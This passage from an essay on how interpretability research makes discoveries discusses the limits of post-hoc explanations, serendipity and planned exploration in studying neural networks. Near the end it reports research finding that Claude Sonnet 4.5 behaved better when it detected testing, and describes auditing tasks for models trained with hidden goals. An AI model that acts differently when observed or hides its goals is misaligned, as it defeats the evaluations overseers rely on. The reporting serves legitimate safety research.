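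Etowah Adams and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, confirmed part of the general finding in 2025. They trained their own autoencoders on ESM-2 and found features related to known causes of heat stability and to where a protein ends up in the cell. This supports the claim that the model contains biologically meaningful features, but it doesn't bear on the missing Nudix label. The support from InterPro isn't fully independent, because InterPro identifies protein families largely from sequence patterns and ESM-2 was also trained on sequences. A laboratory test of what the protein does would be better evidence.

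### Why an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that nobody can establish how the world works just by explaining a network that predicts it well. Let f be the process in the world, h the network and g the explanation of the network. Scientists usually make two checks:

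- Reliability: do the predictions of h match the outcomes of f?
- Faithfulness: does g correctly describe h?

Neither check compares the inner workings of h with those of f, so even a perfect result on both does not show whether the network produces its outputs in the same way as the world produces outcomes. They use "the world's structure" to mean its causes and mechanisms, and what would happen if something were different. They accept that reliability alone can justify trusting a prediction.

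Oh and Jin use a distinction that the philosopher Emily Sullivan applied to machine learning in 2022. A how-possibly explanation gives a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that does produce it. For example, "This chemical piece might be what kills the bacteria" is a how-possibly claim. Oh and Jin argue that a model and its explanation can't establish a how-actually claim by themselves. They add that even a how-possibly claim needs outside support before it deserves attention, such as agreement with existing theory or a way to test it, because it may otherwise describe a quirk of the training data.

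Their simplest example is a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. The maps were right about the networks, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease. They differed because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

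Testing at other hospitals exposed the problem because the coincidence did not hold there. Oh and Jin then consider a coincidence that holds throughout the available data. If sick patients always lay in one position for the X-ray and healthy patients in another, a network that recognised the position would make the same predictions as one that recognised the disease, however many hospitals supplied images. To tell the two networks apart, someone would have to produce an exception, for instance by X-raying every patient in the same position. They would first need to know that position might matter, and that knowledge comes from medicine, not from the network.

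Even a network that is right about every possible input and uses no misleading clues might work differently from the process it predicts. For example, the clock and pizza networks both add correctly but use different methods, and explaining either one doesn't tell you how a child adds.

One reply is to build known causes into the network so that it can only work in the right way. Oh and Jin answer that this structure then comes from the researcher, who had to know it already. The structure also doesn't determine how the network carries out each step, so the same question arises for each step.

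The argument is sound about what a model and its explanation can establish alone, but it leaves out how much they can raise the probability of a hypothesis. If the structure found in the network usually turned out to be real in 20 earlier studies of similar data, a scientist would have reason to give the next such result some credence before testing it. Oh and Jin could rightly reply that this track record is itself outside evidence, but it would be evidence about the method as a whole, so scientists could draw on it for each new claim.

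### What carried the final claim in each case

| Case | What the analysis of the network supplied | What carried the final claim |
|---|---|---|
| Knots | Three measurements worth studying | A proof |
| Antibiotics | Chemical pieces shared by high-scoring molecules | Tests on bacteria and mice |
| Chess | Concepts, with positions that illustrate them | The grandmasters' scores, combined with AlphaZero's record in play |
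| Proteins | A feature active where a label was missing | Support from another database |

As Oh and Jin would expect, each of these claims rests on more than an accurate network and a faithful explanation. The knot theorem depends on the network least. It is a bound on the difference between two quantities, not a claim about causes, so the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually hardly applies. A misleading ranking of the inputs could have wasted the mathematicians' time but could not have made the theorem false.

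In the antibiotic study, experiments showed that the compounds reduce infections in mice, which would be true even if the network had selected them on a faulty basis. Each rationale is only a possible explanation until chemists test it. The evidence about the bacterial membrane, which bears on how the drugs work, came from studying bacteria rather than the network.

Chess is a less obvious fit because AlphaZero's evaluations determine the moves it plays. When a plan wins, that is direct evidence that the plan is good, however the network arrived at it. But a win is weaker evidence for the concept that researchers extract from the activations, because the direction v might represent the reason the moves are good or just something that tends to accompany good moves. The grandmasters' improvement shows that the examples taught them something useful for choosing AlphaZero's moves, but it may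 not be the concept the researchers had in mind.

The protein claim has the least independent support of the four, though it is a small claim. A missing label is easy to check, and a mistake does little harm. Wong and colleagues could likewise be wrong about many of their 283 compounds without losing much time, because testing a compound on bacteria is fairly quick. Researchers have also used explanations of networks to study recessions, where nobody can rerun the economy with one factor changed. In such fields, a how-possibly explanation may go unconfirmed for a long time.

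## How much of the research is unplanned

The researchers who studied knots suspected a connection before they trained a network to look for it, while those who found emergent misalignment were working on something else. A list of famous discoveries can't show whether planned or accidental discovery is more common, because it leaves out planned work that led to ordinary results and accidents that led nowhere.

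### What the discoverers' stories are worth

Most of the evidence about accidental discoveries comes from the discoverers, who gave their accounts after they had succeeded. Other sciences have the same problem. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, examined more than 100 accounts of lucky discoveries, starting from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected such stories since the 1940s. Merton thought many were exaggerated, understated or legends, and he could not verify most of those he tried to check.

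Yaqub gives several reasons why published accounts understate luck. Papers leave out dead ends, and discoverers may worry that admitting to an accident will make them look less competent. Some observations also get lost because a senior colleague doesn't believe them. A student named Scott reported in his master's dissertation that a secretion from the pancreas controls sugar metabolism, but his supervisor dismissed the idea and edited the article before publication. Years later, the supervisor wrote to Scott and accepted much of the blame.

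Accounts can also overstate the role of luck. Grant applicants describe the work they think will win funding, so work that departs from a proposal may look more accidental than it was. An accident makes a better story, too. The account of the forgotten grokking run appears only in a talk and in magazine articles, not in the paper.

Even if every account were honest, the number of discoveries counted as unplanned would depend on where each account begins. Charles Goodyear had been trying to make rubber withstand heat for ten years when he let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and discovered vulcanised rubber. His discovery would seem unplanned in an account that began at the stove.

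Researchers would need records made in advance to estimate reliably how much of their work is unplanned. A laboratory could write down the question behind each project on the day the project starts, then compare it with the main result, and include the projects that produced nothing. The stories about neural networks lack such records, so they show that some discoveries began with unplanned observations but not what share did.

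### Exploring according to a plan

Research without a hypothesis can still be carefully planned. In the 1990s, Friedrich Steinle drew largely on early research into electricity and magnetism to describe "exploratory experimentation". Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four main characteristics in Steinle's account. Experimenters vary the conditions systematically and look for regularities, often of the form "if this, then that". To state these regularities, they often have to revise their concepts or invent new ones. They also try to find the simplest arrangement that still produces the effect.

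The work on scaling laws fits this description well. Kaplan and colleagues varied the conditions systematically, and later researchers had to revise the concept of a model's size. The two-layer transformer without MLPs served as the simplest arrangement for studying induction heads.

Kaplan and colleagues could have been exploring even if they knew what they were looking for. Some of Steinle's experimenters, for example, knew they wanted to produce an electric current by moving a magnet, but they didn't know the rules that determined when a current would appear. Elliott defends a similar view of toxicology.

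In toxicology, too, a surprise led to planned exploration. Toxicologists had usually found that harm rises with the mass of a substance. But with particles less than about 100 nanometres wide, they found that a smaller mass could do as much harm or more if its total surface area was larger. They no longer knew which properties mattered, so in 2005 a working group proposed measuring more than a dozen, including shape, surface charge and porosity. The grokking team likewise followed its accidental discovery with a planned series of runs.

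Some exploration depends on instruments that measure many things at once. A DNA microarray, for example, compares the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment. Sparse autoencoders similarly measure many features in a model's activations, and in both cases searching so widely can produce false hits.

Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object to using the label "exploratory" to excuse any analysis done after the results are in. They think exploration should be a planned, systematic mapping of unknown territory, with its assumptions stated. On this view, researchers should report ordinary and negative results along with striking ones. Zhong and colleagues did so when they reported that most of their addition networks did not neatly fit either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

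### Four types of serendipity

Yaqub sorts lucky discoveries by whether the researchers were trying to solve a particular problem and by what kind of problem the discovery solved. The table gives an older example of each type and the closest match among discoveries about neural networks.

| Type | What happens | Older example | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | A search solves its own problem by an unexpected route | Goodyear's vulcanised rubber | Attention sinks |
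| Walpolian | A search for one thing solves a different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion noticed low white blood cell counts, which led to a cancer treatment | Emergent misalignment |
| Bushian | Undirected work solves an existing problem | A chemist studying sugar noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin | Induction heads, loosely |
| Stephanian | Undirected work solves a problem that arises later | A dropped flask held together because of a film inside it, which led to safety glass | BERT's attention to separators, perhaps |

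Attention sinks are the clearest match, since keeping a few early tokens was an unexpected way to make a chat model run indefinitely. The waves in the addition network also fit, since they were a surprising answer to the question the team had asked. The sentiment neuron fits less well, because Radford and colleagues were looking for a better way to classify reviews and found one, and the single neuron was a separate surprise.

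Induction heads are only a loose example of unplanned discovery, because researchers planned the search for mechanisms. It is unclear whether Clark and colleagues' 2019 observation about separators in BERT helped anyone solve the related problem in chat models four years later.

Several discoveries don't fit the types. The scaling laws and the knot theorem weren't serendipitous, because researchers were searching for roughly what they found. Adversarial examples can't be placed without knowing what Szegedy was trying to do in 2011. Grokking is even harder to place, because it gave researchers a new problem instead of solving one. Emergent misalignment also gave them a new problem, so it only partly fits its place in the table.

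Yaqub's classification of Teflon might help classify grokking. Teflon's discoverer was looking for a refrigerant and found a polymer that was too expensive to use. Yaqub calls this discovery Stephanian, even though the search had a target, and says it became Walpolian when the polymer solved a problem for the builders of the atomic bomb. Grokking could count as Stephanian in the same way, since it later gave researchers a small, checkable case for studying sudden changes in training. But if a discovery's type can change as people find uses for it, the number of discoveries of each type would also depend on when someone counts them.

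The paper also describes four mechanisms behind lucky discoveries: a theory that makes a result stand out as odd, an observer with the right skills or instruments, an error, and contact with other people. Usually more than one is involved. The grokking run was an error, but it became a discovery because the team expected a network in that state to stay wrong and had the results to show that it hadn't. The discovery of emergent misalignment depended on the team's habit of asking models about themselves and on a suggestion from Betley's wife, and involved no error.

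The biologist Salvador Luria thought slightly untidy experiments were often useful, as long as the experimenter knew where the untidiness was and could trace a surprise back to it. This is fairly easy when the experiment is training a neural network. If someone forgets to stop a run, the team can check the log to see how long it lasted and repeat it with the same settings.

### How practitioners organise exploration

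In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, described four stages that he thinks research should go through. Researchers choose a problem (ideation), get to know it (exploration), test hypotheses (understanding), and write up what they found (distillation).

He thinks it is fine to spend time on a single prompt during exploration, or to follow an idea that may be wrong. He warns researchers not to move on as soon as they have a plausible hypothesis. He advises them to look first for anomalies it doesn't explain, and to assume the right answer is probably something they haven't thought of yet.

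A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a researcher gives hypothesis A a probability of 20%, hypothesis B 10%, and everything else 70%. An experiment then produces a result that has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The odds of A against B change from

0.2 : 0.1 = 2 : 1 to (0.2 × 0.8) : (0.1 × 0.2) = 8 : 1.

A now looks strong, but only compared with B. The researcher can't say how likely the result was under an explanation that nobody has proposed, so the calculation doesn't show whether A is probably true. An unexplained anomaly may suggest the missing explanation.

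Nanda wants stricter standards in the understanding stage, including randomly chosen examples, because researchers can easily pick favourable ones without noticing. He exempts claims that something exists, which a single example can establish.

He estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that the authors didn't test. The estimate is a personal impression, and it concerns weak evidence rather than accidental discoveries. But it is a reason to be careful with surprising results, since a researcher excited by one may not look for the boring explanation.

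### How far should researchers plan?

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from its earlier hope of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious version of the older project as "probably dead".

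The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied about the method's usefulness. The team learned more from testing specific predictions, such as the mostly false one that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. It still considers autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but prefers to build a dataset when it already knows what it wants to study.

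Google DeepMind leaves room for curiosity. It suggests that researchers start where interesting behaviour is likely, explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. If they can't find one, it suggests extending the period no more than once.

One of its examples is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, who compared a reasoning model, which writes out its working, with the base model it was trained from. They noticed that the two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The base model could backtrack fairly well once given the word, so they suspected that training had mostly taught the reasoning model when to backtrack. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning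 model controlled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The researchers chose this test after forming the hypothesis, which the team's advice allows. That is reasonable because the hybrid could have failed. However, the team calls its account of the project "stylised", so the real sequence was probably less tidy.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic works on similar problems, has made part of the case for looser exploration. Both sides can claim his team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a success. When Anthropic tested the model before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but partly because the model could detect that it was being tested. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction might itself have contained something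 related to misalignment, although Nanda's team doubts it. No method, including sparse autoencoders, worked better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

For Nanda's team, this shows the value of simple methods and a concrete task. But Lindsey's team had begun by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in ordinary use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. In another project he supervised, Christina Lu's team spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before noticing that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to represent the model's assistant character. A two-week limit might have ended the project before then.

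Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance. The team's own search through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training was much less productive until they had a tentative goal.

Richard, a commenter on the team's post, objects more broadly that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important science. He points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team claims that too many researchers already prefer such work, but it gives no figures and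 admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is.

The examples of Newton and Darwin are weak evidence, as success stories usually are, because we rarely hear about the people whose curiosity led nowhere. The discoveries about neural networks don't clearly favour either directed or undirected research. Yaqub notes that luck is not in itself an argument for undirected research, because two of the four types occur during a search for something specific. Attention sinks and emergent misalignment both came from projects with a definite question. These teams needed the freedom to follow up something unexpected, and a two-week check would probably have allowed that.

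The stronger evidence against the pragmatic approach is that researchers found grokking and induction heads in toy models and very small language models. Nanda's team doesn't include these among the places it recommends exploring, and asks for a better justification before anyone studies them. The team could answer that its goal is safer AI, not general knowledge of networks, and that large models now show behaviour that small ones didn't. This is a good answer for someone who shares that goal, but other researchers still have a reason to keep exploring small networks.

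### Can AI agents notice what nobody asked about?

AI agents now carry out some of these investigations, which Google DeepMind counts among the field's successes. It also suggests testing the agents on a task first given to people, in which investigators try to discover a hidden goal that a model has been trained to have. The team warns that the original version was too easy in one respect, because investigators could find the answer with a clever search of the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents.

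Even a harder version would measure only whether an agent can find something it has been told to look for. To test whether an agent notices anything else, researchers could give it an ordinary assignment and plant an unrelated oddity in the model, without mentioning the oddity or rewarding the agent for finding it. They could then check whether the agent reported the oddity and how many false alarms it raised in models without one.
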